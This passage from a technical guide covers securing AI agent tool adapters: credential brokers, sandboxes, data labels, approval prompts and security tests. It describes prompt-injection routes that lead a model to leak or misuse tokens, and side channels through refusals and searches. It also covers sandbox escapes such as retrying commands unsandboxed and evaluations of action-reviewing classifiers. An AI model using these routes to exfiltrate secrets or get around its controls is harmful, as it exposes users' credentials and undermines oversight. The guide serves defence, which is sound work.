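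Once a token is in the context, the model can put it in a `fetch_url` query string, a pull request's description or a line of a committed file. An injected instruction can make the model do this even if it arrives many calls after the token. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) points out that a secret can also leak without an attacker, when a read tool places it in the context and the model then includes it in an ordinary message. The context usually also goes to the model's provider and into saved transcripts. Developers should therefore revoke any token that has entered the context, as they would one published by mistake.

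Agent skills are packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent. Agent software captures what these scripts print and adds it to the context, so a leftover debugging line can expose a login token to the model. Estimates of how often skills leak secrets this way differ widely. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, examined 17,022 skills, running the suspicious ones with fake credentials. They found 352, about 2%, that exposed sensitive values through debugging output or similar channels. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, reviewed code from a different registry of 48,682 skills. They confirmed only 22 that print a genuine secret and estimated about 125 more, together 0.3%. Part of the gap may be because Chen and colleagues ran skills, which reveals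 secrets that exist only at run time. They also seem to count more kinds of value, since their examples include user IDs.

### Routes to the model and their remedies

| Route | How the secret gets through | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | A tool has a `token` field, so the token must be in the context before the call | Declare no field for credentials, so that the closed schema rejects one |
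| Environment variables | Programs that the adapter starts inherit its variables, and a test prints them | Start each program with a short list of harmless variables |
| Remote URLs | A git remote's address contains a token, and a list of remotes includes it | Supply the token separately for each connection, and return the repository's name |
| Echoed headers | A service includes the request's headers in a debugging page or an error | Return only declared fields |
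| Stack traces | The error text includes the failed request or the values of variables | Return a category of error and keep the trace in a private log |
| Command output | A verbose option prints the headers that the program sent | Turn the option off, and return only the parts of the output that the model needs |
| Logs | The host captures what the adapter prints, or the log file is in the workspace | Log where the agent can't read, and store tokens in a type that prints as a placeholder |
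| Files the agent reads | A settings file in the workspace holds a database password | Keep real secrets outside the workspace, and give the project test credentials of no value |

Passing a secret to another program as a command-line argument is also unsafe, because other processes on the machine can often read it. Chen and colleagues found 77 skills that passed credentials in command lines, process parameters or URLs. Another skill wrote a private signing key to a temporary directory that any local program could read. Passing the secret through standard input avoids both problems.

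Credentials in files are the hardest to keep from the agent because `read_file` is meant to return file contents. The adapter can refuse to read files with names such as `.env`, but it would still return the contents of a copy named `settings-old.txt`.

### How a credential broker handles a request

A credential broker is a component that attaches a secret to an approved request so that the agent never holds it. For `open_pull_request`, it works like this:

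1. The adapter validates the call and reduces it to an operation on a resource, such as creating a pull request in repository 4182. The repository is a host-set value.
2. The adapter sends the broker the operation, the repository's ID and the approved content. The model supplies neither the name of a credential nor the address of a service.
3. The broker identifies the agent from the connection or process that sent the request, never from the arguments, and checks that this agent may perform the operation.
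4. The broker selects or requests a short-lived token that covers only this kind of operation on this repository. GitHub, for example, can issue an app a token that is limited to chosen repositories and permissions and expires after an hour.
5. The broker builds the final request with an address from its own configuration, and only then attaches the token. If it attached the token earlier, a refused request could carry the token into an error message or a log.
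6. The broker sends the request over HTTPS and verifies the service's certificate.
7. The broker passes the reply to the adapter, without the request's headers, and the adapter builds the model's result from it.

Redirects can undo the sixth step. Many HTTP libraries drop the standard `Authorization` header when a redirect leads to a different host, but keep custom headers such as GitLab's `PRIVATE-TOKEN`. The broker should turn off automatic redirects and treat a redirected write as an error. For a read, it can check the new address from scratch and attach the token only if the scheme, host and port are unchanged. Downloads often redirect to a storage service through a temporary signed address. That request needs no token, but the signed address is a secret and shouldn't reach the model.

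A broker stops the model from reading a token, but not from misusing it. Novita, which offers sandboxes for agents, states in its documentation that code in the sandbox can use a secret at approved hosts but can't read its value. If the token grants permission to delete branches and the broker allows the request, an injected instruction can still cause the model to delete one.

### Where the broker runs

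The simplest broker is a function inside the adapter. MCP's November 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol (2025)) effectively describes this arrangement when it directs local servers that communicate through standard input and output to take their credentials from the environment. Because the function has access to the details of each operation, it can choose a narrow token, but any flaw that lets an attacker run code in the adapter also exposes the credentials.

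Moving the broker to a separate process removes the secret from the adapter's memory. The process should run under a different account or in a separate container, since programs under the same account can often inspect each other. ZenML, which makes tools for machine-learning workflows, documents an example where a worker sends its HTTP traffic through a small container. The container holds the token and adds the `Authorization` header, so the worker never has the token.

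A network proxy works in a similar way but covers any program in a sandbox, including scripts the agent has just written. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a proxy that runs on the developer's machine. It intercepts requests from the sandbox, finds the matching credential and overwrites the authentication header. Programs in the sandbox see only the placeholder `proxy-managed`. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) announced a comparable service in April, whose handlers hold the secrets outside the sandbox.

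| Broker | Who can read the secret | What it knows about the request | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the adapter's process | The adapter and anyone who takes it over | The exact operation and resource | One flaw exposes the secret |
| Separate process | The broker | Whatever the adapter sends, which can include the operation | Another program to run and protect |
| Network proxy | The proxy | The host, and the path and body if it decrypts the traffic | Certificates, and rules for each service |

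A proxy has to decrypt an HTTPS request to add a header to it. According to 21st.dev's *Security & limits*, its sandboxes trust a special root certificate, which lets the proxy read the request, insert the credential and open a new encrypted connection to the real service. Programs that accept only a particular certificate won't connect through the proxy. The sandbox also holds a short-lived token, but a thief could use it only to reach the proxy and the credentials assigned to that sandbox.

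E2B, another sandbox provider, warns that its rules for injecting secrets don't restrict network access by themselves, so developers also have to configure which hosts the sandbox may contact. Its proxy looks up the secret's current value for each request, which should make it easy to replace a token during a task. Docker's *Credentials* describes an option for custom secrets that replaces a placeholder anywhere it appears in traffic to a given domain, including request bodies, which helps with services that expect a key there. But if the agent put the placeholder in a public comment on that domain, the proxy would, by this description, publish the real secret. A proxy that writes the secret only to a fixed header avoids this problem.

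For the four tools in the example, a separate process is probably best, because the broker can work with operations and repository IDs. A proxy is better once the agent can run arbitrary code that needs to log in somewhere. The makers' documentation describes how these products should work but is not evidence that they withstand attack.

### Why an adapter must not pass tokens through

A remote adapter handles two different tokens. The host sends one when it calls the adapter, and the adapter needs another to access the repository host. MCP forbids using the first token for both, even though that would save a login.

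Model Context Protocol's current *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the client to name the adapter it wants to use when it requests a token. The adapter must check that the token was issued for it and reject any other. If the adapter calls another service, it must use a separate token from that service's authorization server. The specification also recommends short-lived access tokens.

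If the repository host accepted the first token, anyone who held it could call the host directly and skip the adapter's checks. Model Context Protocol also warns that when tokens are passed through, the service's audit logs may show the wrong party as the source of a request. If an adapter doesn't check that a token was issued for it, a thief could use a token stolen from an unrelated service.

rmcp-openapi-server's *Token passthrough violates MCP specification*, an issue on the project's own tracker, reports a server that forwarded the client's `Authorization` header straight to the services behind it. The issue treats compliance as a real design problem. An adapter with its own login at each service has to obtain, store and renew tokens for every user, which is the work that passing tokens through avoids. Token exchange, a standard extension of the OAuth login protocol, can reduce this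 work where the service supports it, by trading the first token for a new one limited to a particular resource.

### Building the response from declared fields

The service's reply can leak a secret even when the request was safe. This invented reply to `open_pull_request` has three leaks in one place:

```json
{"number": 212, "state": "open",
 "clone_url": "https://agent:tok_7Q2mX9@git.example/acme/app.git",
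 "debug": {"authorization": "Basic YWdlbnQ6dG9rXzdRMm1YOQ=="},
 "log": ["login with tok_7Q", "2mX9 accepted"]}
```

Many adapters would search this text for anything that looks like a token and delete it. It is safer to start with an empty result and copy in only what the model needs:

```python
def build_result(reply: dict) -> dict:
    number, state = reply["number"], reply["state"]
    if type(number) is not int or state not in ("open", "closed"):
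        raise UnexpectedReply()
    return {"number": number, "state": state,
            "url": f"{REPOSITORY_URL}/pull/{number}"}
```

The model then receives this:

```json
{"number": 212, "state": "open",
 "url": "https://git.example/acme/app/pull/212"}
```

The function builds the link from an address set by the host and a number, so it copies no free text from the service, which also removes a route for prompt injection. If the service adds a field, it won't reach the model until the adapter's author declares it.

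MCP lets an adapter publish an output schema with these fields, but few do. Millstone and colleagues note that 234 of the 1,856 tools in a survey by Shi and colleagues had such a schema.

### What pattern-based redaction misses

Suppose a filter looks for `tok_` followed by six letters or digits. It finds the token in `clone_url` and misses the other two copies. The `debug` field contains the account name and token in Base64, the encoding HTTP Basic authentication normally uses, so the filter misses this copy even though nobody tried to hide it. The log splits the token across two lines, and neither part matches the pattern.

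Adding the Base64 form of the token to the filter would catch this copy, but Base64 encodes three bytes at a time, so the token's encoded form can change with the length of the account name before it. An agent that can run code can also print a secret backwards, or print half of it in each of two calls. Chen and colleagues found a Base64-encoded client secret in a published skill.

Patterns also flag harmless text. When Li and colleagues searched skill code for printed credentials, 433 skills had what looked like a credential near the print statement, but only 22 printed a real secret. The search missed real leaks too. In a sample of 100 skills without such evidence, six leaked a secret, and in five of those the code read the secret in a different function or file.

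Redaction is still worth using for free text such as source files, where the adapter can't declare every field. Because the broker issued the tokens, it can search for their exact values and common encodings as well as general patterns. A match should also raise an alarm and revoke the token, because another copy may have got past the filter.

### Policy enforcement at the tool boundary

Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE), which Millstone and colleagues presented in August 2026, applies declared fields to whole business records. It is a proxy between the agent and a service such as the issue tracker Jira. The service's credential stays behind the proxy, and a connector translates each call into an operation, a resource and a set of fields.

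The platform that runs the agent attaches the agent's identity to each call, outside the arguments. The identity determines which policy applies, so if the model could supply it, an injected instruction could get the model to impersonate an agent with wider access.

The data owner writes one policy, and a second policy can narrow it for a particular agent. The agent receives at most the fields that both policies permit, so adding a second policy can't widen access. Before a call runs, OBPE can refuse it, hold it for approval or narrow the query. Afterwards, OBPE removes forbidden records and then forbidden fields, masks sensitive values in what remains, and finally cleans the surrounding data, such as error details.

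The evaluation used 71 tasks on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, a workplace service system, with four models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It included 3,621 trials across all comparisons. Of the main results below, a language model judged those in the last two rows, and the others come from recorded traces.

| Outcome | No data-handling rules | Rules in the prompt | Rules in the prompt and OBPE |
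|---|---|---|---|
| Protected data entered the context | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| The answer contained an exact protected value | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| A forbidden change took effect | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| The agent fulfilled the task | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| The agent completed allowed work safely | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

Rules in the prompt led the models to disclose less in their answers but barely changed what entered the context. A test of final answers alone would therefore overstate the rules' effectiveness. With OBPE, the share of trials with any of the first three outcomes fell from 57.6% to 0.2%. With each scenario weighted equally, the reduction was 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9).

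The lower completion rate doesn't measure how often OBPE would obstruct ordinary work, because the tasks were chosen to trigger the policies. Twelve of the 71 were requests that OBPE was meant to refuse or hold, and the judge counted all twelve as unfulfilled.

A separate test added the protections one at a time for a single model. Controls on whole records prevented failures in 46.7% of trials. Removing fields raised this to 69.4%, and masking whole values and guarding writes raised it to 88.6%. Masking patterns in free text raised it to 100% by catching credentials in text that the agent was allowed to read. Millstone and colleagues still describe pattern matching as "best effort", because the test text contained only the secrets they had put there.

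With OBPE in place, four answers still included a protected email address that the model had never received. The model worked out the address from a person's name and the company's usual format. In another trial, it filtered records by a hidden email field and learned about the addresses from the number of matches. The same method can expose a credential. If a search tool hides a file's contents but reports whether `tok_7` occurs in it, the model can work out the token one character at a time. A search must therefore skip any file or field that the agent isn't allowed to read.

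The evaluation doesn't cover live services, MCP connections, the production system's write controls, lasting human approvals or limits that depend on earlier calls. The threat model excludes timing, a compromised proxy, malicious policy authors and any path around the proxy. OBPE is based on Redpanda Data's production system, and the researchers work for the company, so an independent test would be valuable.

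### What a refusal can reveal

A blocked call can reveal information even when it returns no protected data. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) gives the example of an agent that learns a file exists because the error mentions permissions instead of a missing file. The agent can then report this in an allowed message. Systems that track where data came from may miss the leak, because no data from the file reached the agent.

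One refusal usually reveals little, but an agent can make many attempts. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so 20 answers can distinguish up to about a million possibilities. An error that gives one of eight reasons can carry three bits. Limiting the number of refused calls and giving fewer distinct reasons both reduce how much an agent can learn.

Chinaei's system, ARM, records each refusal and treats the next tool call as possibly influenced by it, since nobody can see what the model inferred from the refusal. ARM blocked all three attack scenarios in the paper, while a simpler tracker blocked none. Three scenarios are too few to show how the rule affects ordinary work. It could be very disruptive, because after most refusals an agent's next call is a corrected version of the same request.

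Errors still have to be useful enough for the model to act on. A reasonable compromise is to explain whatever the agent is already entitled to know, which includes why a malformed request failed. For protected resources of any kind, as for private repositories, the message should be the same whether or not the resource exists:

| Situation | Error for the model | Detail for the private log |
|---|---|---|
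| A missing file inside the workspace | `tests/test_date.py` does not exist. | None needed |
| A path or link that leads outside, whether or not the target exists | Only files in the workspace are available. | The resolved path |
| A token that has expired or lacks a permission | The repository host refused access. Ask the user to reconnect the account. | The token's ID and the missing permission |
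| A call that needs approval | This call is waiting for approval. | The rule and the approver |

The second row is easy to get wrong. An adapter that resolves links first may report a missing file when the outside target doesn't exist and a forbidden file when it does. Even if the messages match, response times can reveal whether the target exists.

Filtered results raise a similar problem. Millstone and colleagues note that an agent may treat a filtered list as complete, while a warning may reveal that protected records exist. The adapter can put a fixed sentence in the tool's description, such as "Results include only records available to this agent." This tells the model that the list may be incomplete without revealing whether protected records exist, because the sentence is the same for every call.

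## Limiting the damage when a check fails or a valid call is harmful

An adapter can cause harm by performing an operation it should have refused, as when a containment check misses a link and `read_file` returns the developer's private key. It can also cause harm by correctly performing a permitted operation that the developer would not have wanted. A sandbox helps with failed checks because the operating system refuses what the adapter's code wrongly allowed. It helps much less with harmful valid calls, because they stay within every limit the host has set.

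### Four valid calls that publish a key

In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a developer who asks an agent to set up a project by copying a configuration file from another one, and then to publish the new project on GitHub. The file contains an API key, which the agent publishes too. They saw this happen with Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

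In the running example, suppose the host also lets the agent read an older project, `/srv/ws/billing`, and that the repository for `/srv/ws/app` is public.

| Call | What the adapter checks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `read_file` on the billing project's `.env` | The file is in a directory that the host opened for reading | Allow |
| `write_file` to `.env` | The path is in the workspace and outside `.git` | Allow |
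| `stage_files` with `.env` | It is a small regular file in the repository | Allow |
| `open_pull_request` | The host set the repository | Allow |

Every check gave the correct verdict, but the key is now public. Git would not have staged the file if the project's `.gitignore` listed it, but a new project may not have that entry yet. Nobody attacked the developer in the case Adam and colleagues describe, but an attacker could cause the same leak by adding a line to a setup guide recommending that developers copy the billing project's settings. The attacker could then read the key in the pull request.

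### A sandbox for each adapter

Each adapter needs only a small part of what the developer's account can reach:

| Adapter | Files | Network |
|---|---|---|
| `read_file` | Read the workspace | None |
| `stage_files` | Read the workspace, write git's data directory | None |
| `fetch_url` | None | The outbound proxy |
| `open_pull_request` | Read git's data directory | The credential broker |

They also need to read their own programs and libraries. On Linux, the host could start `read_file` with bubblewrap, a widely used sandboxing program:

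```sh
bwrap --ro-bind /usr /usr --symlink usr/lib /lib --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
      --ro-bind /srv/ws/app /srv/ws/app \
      --unshare-all --clearenv --die-with-parent \
      /usr/local/bin/read-file-adapter
```

Bubblewrap starts with an empty file system and adds only the listed directories, here read-only. `--unshare-all` cuts the adapter off from the network, which it doesn't need because it communicates with the host through standard input and output. `--clearenv` removes environment variables, which may contain tokens. The sibling directory doesn't exist inside the sandbox, so the string-prefix flaw in Anthropic's filesystem server would have exposed nothing here. A link that an attacker swaps in during a check-to-use race would also point to a path that doesn't exist there. *My Credentials, Please* replayed its 150 confirmed flaws in a sandbox, and the sandbox contained all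 of them.

A single sandbox around all four adapters is easier to set up, but it has to allow everything that any of them needs. A flawed `read_file` could then send out what it reads over the network access that only `fetch_url` needs. Separate sandboxes take more work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring.

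Developers may also assume that a sandbox covers their adapters when it doesn't. According to Anthropic, the sandbox in its coding agent, Claude Code, restricts only shell commands, and local MCP servers run outside it with the user's full access. By default, sandboxed commands can still read most files on the computer, including credential files. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has changed a setting. Claude Code may also retry a failed command outside the sandbox, and it does so without prompting the user if an existing rule allows the command.

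Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes a separate command, `srt`, that can start a single MCP server in a sandbox. `srt` blocks writes to the project's git hooks and configuration, which closes the main route for the git and file-writing combination described earlier. On Linux, it builds its list of blocked files at launch, so a repository the agent creates later isn't protected. If `srt` finds no settings file, it still starts normally with strict defaults, so a successful start doesn't prove that the developer's settings are in force.

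### What a sandbox can't distinguish

In the example with the key, the host would add the billing project to the `read_file` sandbox, and every step would still succeed. The operating system controls access to files and connections without information about what they mean. It treats a `.env` file containing a key the same as one containing a debugging option, and a push to a public repository the same as a push to a private one on the same host.

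Anthropic warns that data could leave its sandbox through an allowed host, and that a program might also bypass the sandbox's proxy through domain fronting. By default, the proxy relies on the host name that the program supplies and doesn't decrypt the traffic, so the program might name an allowed host but reach a different one behind the same service.

Adam and colleagues tested a sandbox with one fixed policy on recorded agent sessions. Each scenario had an intended version and a harmful one:

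| Scenario | Intended version | Harmful version |
|---|---|---|
| The agent saves a key and edits a shell startup file | Blocked, wrongly | Blocked |
| A file-writing tool is used on source code | Allowed | Allowed, wrongly: the tool secretly reported usage data about proprietary code |
| The agent copies a `.env` file and publishes the project | Allowed | Allowed, wrongly: the file held a key |

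Their own prototype gave the right result in all six cases. The tool's developer wraps each file and network operation in a small sandbox, which receives a new policy with every call. An automated analysis of the tool's code then confirms that no operation bypasses its sandbox. In the publishing scenario, the policy can hide `.env` from the git command while still letting the rest of the project reach GitHub.

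However, the experiment assumed that the policy was correct and that the file's sensitivity was already known. It shows that limits on individual calls can enforce a good decision, but making that decision is harder. The prototype also covers only tools written in Rust, and the three scenarios are too few to estimate how often it would fail.

### Limits on combinations of tools

Whether `open_pull_request` is safe depends on what the agent read earlier, which the adapter can't see. The host can, because every call passes through it. It can label data by origin and restrict where labelled data may go. In the example, it would label everything from the billing project as private:

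| Call | Effect on labels | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `read_file` on the billing project's `.env` | The model's context becomes private | Allow |
| `write_file` to `.env` | The new file becomes private | Allow |
| `stage_files` with `.env` | The pending commit becomes private | Allow |
| `open_pull_request` to a public repository | None | Refuse, or ask the developer |

The label depends on the file's location, so the host doesn't have to recognise a key. It applies to the whole context because nobody can reliably determine which part of the context influenced a later argument. Files need labels too. *My Credentials, Please* points out that one tool can write attacker-controlled text to a file that a second tool later reads, and that data can leak through the pair even when each tool stays within its own boundary.

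Labels tend to spread until they block useful work. Once the agent has read one private file, this rule stops every public pull request for the rest of the session, including those unrelated to billing. The host could instead publish from a fresh context that has never held private data, and check the labels of the files in the commit. This is more precise if each file gets its label when the agent writes it.

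A late refusal can also leave earlier changes in place. After the host refuses the pull request, `.env` is still staged, and the developer may later publish it by hand. Adam and colleagues suggest treating a group of calls as a transaction, so that either all the changes take effect or none do. That works for local files and git, but a host can't recall an email or a web request.

Calls that are each valid can add up to harm. Reading one customer's record may be ordinary support work, but reading all of them is a data leak. Surapani and colleagues name limits on accumulated actions and enforcement at run time as the two main unresolved gaps in agent authorisation. Simple counters can provide some of these limits. For example, the host could allow one pull request per task and cap how much data `fetch_url` sends to each site.

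### How well people review calls

Hosts often leave the remaining decisions to the user, but people who approve many calls stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule to approve some shell commands automatically. Many of these rules covered any Python or Node.js command, which permits almost anything.

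Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier, a model that reviews each action in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

The result for people is bad enough to matter even if the study exaggerates it, which it may. The testers worked on a practice project and had little to lose, and Anthropic published the study to justify making the classifier the default. The article gives no rate for safe commands that the classifier wrongly blocks. Its other evidence is mixed:

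- After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it still missed 7% of the synthetic attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, had inserted into coding sessions. It had missed 12% before.
- In a test of 72 prompt injection scenarios by another company, no attack succeeded against three Claude models with the classifier on. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without it, so the test says little about what the classifier adds.

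Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts. This suggests that people read more carefully when questions are infrequent and have some substance. But they may reject plans mostly because they prefer another approach, so the difference doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous one. In the running example, the host could let the agent read, write and stage files without approval, and ask the user only before the agent opens a pull request.

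### Showing and recording the resolved operation

The developer can judge a request only if the screen shows what will happen. For the pull request with the key, the host could show either of these:

| Source of the text | What the developer reads |
|---|---|
| The model's arguments | Open a pull request titled "Set up project"? |
| The resolved operation | Publish four files to `acme/app`, which anyone can read? One of them, `.env`, is a copy of a file from the billing project. |

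The first prompt would be accurate, and almost anyone would approve it. Automated reviewers benefit from the same details. Anthropic now gives its classifier information about whether a push's destination is public, private or trusted, and about uncommitted work a git command could destroy.

Approving a call also doesn't restrict the adapter's process, which can still read any file that the user can. The approval has to be bound to the resolved operation, as with the commit ID in the pull request procedure, and the sandbox has to limit what the process can do.

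The log should record what the adapter executed, since the model's arguments may not reveal it:

```json
{"time": "2026-10-07T09:14:22Z", "task": "t-381", "user": "dev-17",
 "tool": "open_pull_request",
 "executed": {"repository_id": 4182, "visibility": "public",
              "base": "9c1e07b", "commit": "3f9a2d4"},
 "labels": ["private"], "decision": "approved", "approver": "dev-17",
 "result": {"pull_request": 212}}
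```

An investigator can use the commit ID to recover every published file. If the adapter writes the log entry before the operation and adds the result afterwards, a crash leaves an unfinished entry instead of no trace. The log should be stored where the agent can't write to it. According to Surapani and colleagues, people should be able to trace every consequential action to a person, confirm that it stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions.

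### Narrow tools or a shell in a sandbox

All of this assumes the agent works through narrow tools such as `stage_files`. Many developers instead give it a general shell inside a sandbox and let it run any command.

There is strong evidence that models work better with a shell than with typed tools. *Is Bash All You Need?* (September 2026) compared five interfaces on two benchmarks of office work, using Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. With only a shell, the models scored 21.8 to 24.5 percentage points higher than with typed tools on one benchmark and 4.8 to 7.4 points higher on the other. They also used 19% to 72% fewer tokens. Adding typed tools to the shell brought no detectable gain.

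*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) found an even larger difference in April. Across three business platforms and four models, agents with a terminal completed 73% to 79% of tasks, while agents with predefined tools completed 33% to 39%. Agents with predefined tools completed 12% to 19% of tasks on ServiceNow, but 56% to 69% on the platform where they did best, compared with 68% to 77% for terminal agents there. This suggests that missing or awkward tools explain much of the difference, and that a better set of tools would reduce it. The terminal agents took 1.7 to 2.8 times as long per task.

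Security is also an argument for the shell. The flaws described earlier in Anthropic's git and filesystem servers were missing or faulty checks on paths, options or repositories. A sandboxed shell doesn't depend on such checks, because the operating system enforces the boundary. Many more people have examined the operating system than any one adapter. The developer still has to configure the sandbox correctly, and exceptions accumulate. For example, Anthropic notes that Docker doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox, and a command that the user exempts runs with full access.

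The case for narrow tools is that they allow checks on what an action means. `open_pull_request` can refuse a public repository or a commit with a private file, but a sandbox can inspect only a process and an encrypted connection. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026), a comparison from October, argues that MCP allows separate permissions for each tool and user and a structured audit record, while shell access is all or nothing and shell history is unreliable. It concedes that a shell is faster for simple tasks and needs less setup. The best experimental support for narrow control is probably the publishing scenario of Adam and colleagues, where the fixed sandbox did not stop the key from leaking. None of these studies measures how often each arrangement leads to harm, so the comparison is largely between task success and security arguments.

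The shell also does better in the benchmarks on work where a sandbox protects least. When an agent changes records in ServiceNow, the changes happen on ServiceNow's servers, so restrictions on local files have no effect and only the permissions of the agent's account limit the damage.

*Is Bash All You Need?* recommends giving the model a shell if developers can isolate arbitrary execution. If security or compliance requires a fixed set of tools, it recommends letting the model write programs that can act only through typed tools. This approach used fewer tokens than ordinary tool calls, with similar results, but generally did worse than the shell.

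The two approaches combine well for a coding agent. A shell with no credentials and no direct network access can edit files, run tests and search the project. Narrow tools backed by a credential broker can handle whatever leaves the workspace. The shell must have no other way to reach outside the workspace, or the model could bypass those tools. Builds that download packages usually also need a proxy that allows access only to the package registries.

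### Security guidance in tool descriptions

SPELLSMITH, which Shi and colleagues proposed in July 2026, tries to prevent harmful calls without changing the adapter's code. It addresses what they call taint-style flaws, in which an outside value reaches a sensitive operation such as a command or a file access. They wanted an alternative to code repairs because a typical repair changed about 204 lines across three files, and maintainers took an average of 37 days to make one. They also saw tool descriptions as an unused opportunity, since only 7% of those they surveyed mentioned any security restriction.

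The system works in three steps:

1. A model reads the tool's name, description and schema, and estimates which sensitive operation the tool performs, which arguments an attacker might influence and which kinds of flaw could result.
2. SPELLSMITH adds this to the tool's description, with instructions on which requests to reject and what to check before a call.
3. Before a call runs, the model has to reconsider whether it fits the user's intent and the tool's purpose, and whether the arguments look dangerous. If not, it revises or abandons the call.

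The test used 792 malicious prompts based on real flaws, covering 130 tools on 45 servers. Many of the prompts used jailbreaks, which are phrasings designed to get around a model's safety training. The only model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The table shows the share of attack attempts that succeeded:

| Tool description | Without reconsideration | With reconsideration |
|---|---|---|
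| Original | 56.61% | 2.19% |
| General warning about this type of flaw | 21.63% | 0.67% |
| Warning about the wrong flaw | 9.89% | 0.17% |
| Warning about the flaw that SPELLSMITH identified | 6.69% | 0.04% |

With both measures, attacks succeeded for only one of the 792 prompts. Reconsideration accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks, and it requires a change to the host, so an adapter's author can't get the best result by editing descriptions alone.

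In the third row, a warning about the wrong flaw worked almost as well as the correct one and much better than a general warning. The warning may simply have made the model less likely to call the tool at all, in which case it probably refused some legitimate calls too. The score doesn't penalize this, since a description that made the model refuse everything would have scored 0%, the best possible result. Shi and colleagues didn't test harmless requests, so we don't know how often the model refused legitimate calls.

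The attacks also came in the user's prompt, whereas the main threat to an adapter is text in files and web pages. Nobody rewrote the prompts to defeat the new descriptions. The paper's introduction mentions an evaluation of robustness against adversarial attacks and a comparison with code fixes, but its evaluation section reports neither.

Guidance of this kind can't replace a check in code, even if the numbers hold up for newer models. It influences only a model that reads it, and the web page that reaches a local MCP server through DNS rebinding sends its calls directly, without going through a model. When a model does read the guidance, an attacker can keep trying new phrasings until one works. A correct containment check rejects `../payroll/staff.csv` however persuasive the request is, and its author can test it on the inputs that matter. Code fixes can also fail, as did the four incomplete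 repairs that Shi and colleagues found, but other people can reproduce and correct those failures.

The guidance is still useful when the developer can't repair an adapter because it is remote or proprietary, or during the weeks before a patch arrives. Stating plainly in the `read_file` description that the adapter refuses paths outside the workspace would also prevent some failed calls by an honest model.

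## Testing an adapter

Ordinary tests confirm that permitted calls work, but security tests also have to confirm that the adapter did nothing it shouldn't have. The response may not show this. For example, Anthropic's git server returned its usual success message when it copied a file from outside the repository into git's database. A security test therefore has to check the files, the outgoing connections and the logs as well as the response.

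The test plan has seven steps:

| Step | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|
| State each rule as a property | No observation could ever contradict the rule |
| Write tables of accepted and refused requests | A wrong verdict, or a refused call that changed a file or opened a connection |
| Generate inputs | A response with text from outside the workspace, a crash or a hang |
| Compare parsers | The program that checks a request and the program that acts on it read different values |
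| Test sequences of calls | A leak, or a changed setting that other tools rely on, after any call |
| Test races and failures | An outside file read or changed, a half-finished operation, a secret in a log |
| Test the installed version | The copy on the user's machine accepts a request that the released code refuses |

### Rules as properties

A property is a statement that must hold for every input. "The adapter validates paths" is too vague to test, because it doesn't say what would prove it wrong. These properties are specific enough:

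| Adapter | Property | Evidence of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| `read_file` | Everything it returns comes from regular files in `/srv/ws/app` | The response contains text from another file |
| `stage_files` | It changes only git's data, and only for the files in the call | Another file has changed, or git's database holds an outside file |
| `fetch_url` | It connects only to public addresses of listed hosts | A test server on a private address receives a connection |
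| `open_pull_request` | Its token reaches only the repository host | The token appears in a response or a log |

All four also need a property for ordinary use, that every permitted call succeeds. Otherwise an adapter that refuses everything would pass.

Planted secrets make leaks easy to recognise. Before each test, the setup writes long random strings to files outside the workspace, using a different string for the sibling directory, a stand-in for the developer's home directory, and the target of each link. If one of these strings appears in a response, the adapter has leaked it, and the string shows which file it came from. The test should also search logs and outgoing requests, and should check for common encodings of the strings, such as Base64. Finding no match is weaker evidence than finding one, because the adapter could have returned a secret in a form the test didn't search for.

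Git compresses the files in its database, so a text search won't find a secret there. But git names each file's contents by their hash, so a test can compute the name that the outside file would have and check whether it exists:

```sh
id=$(git hash-object --no-filters /srv/ws/payroll/staff.csv)
git --git-dir="$GIT_DIR" cat-file -e "$id" && echo "FAIL: outside file stored"
```

### Tables of accepted and refused requests

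The simplest tests are fixed requests with known verdicts. Every published flaw in a similar adapter deserves a row:

| Call | Correct verdict | What to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| `read_file` on `src/dates.py` | Accept | The response matches the file |
| `read_file` on `../app-archive/plan.md` | Refuse | No planted secret in the response |
| `read_file` on a link to an outside directory, with a trailing slash | Refuse | No file names from that directory |
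| `stage_files` with the path `--force` | Refuse | Git's list of staged files is unchanged |
| `fetch_url` on a listed page that redirects to a private address | Refuse | The test server there received no connection |
| `open_pull_request`, when the host's error repeats the token | Return a general error | No token in the response or the log |

Some rows must contain requests for a repository or directory other than the configured one, to catch flaws like the git server ignoring its `--repository` setting. Adapter authors can also use Liu's method of removing one check at a time. If every test still passes without a check, the table needs another row to cover it.

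*MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026), a test suite for MCP servers, attributes many failures to four mistakes: rules that exist only in a tool's description, overly permissive destination fields, missing validation in the server, and incomplete logs. All four are easy to cover in such a table. For instance, a test can call the tool directly with a value that only its description forbids.

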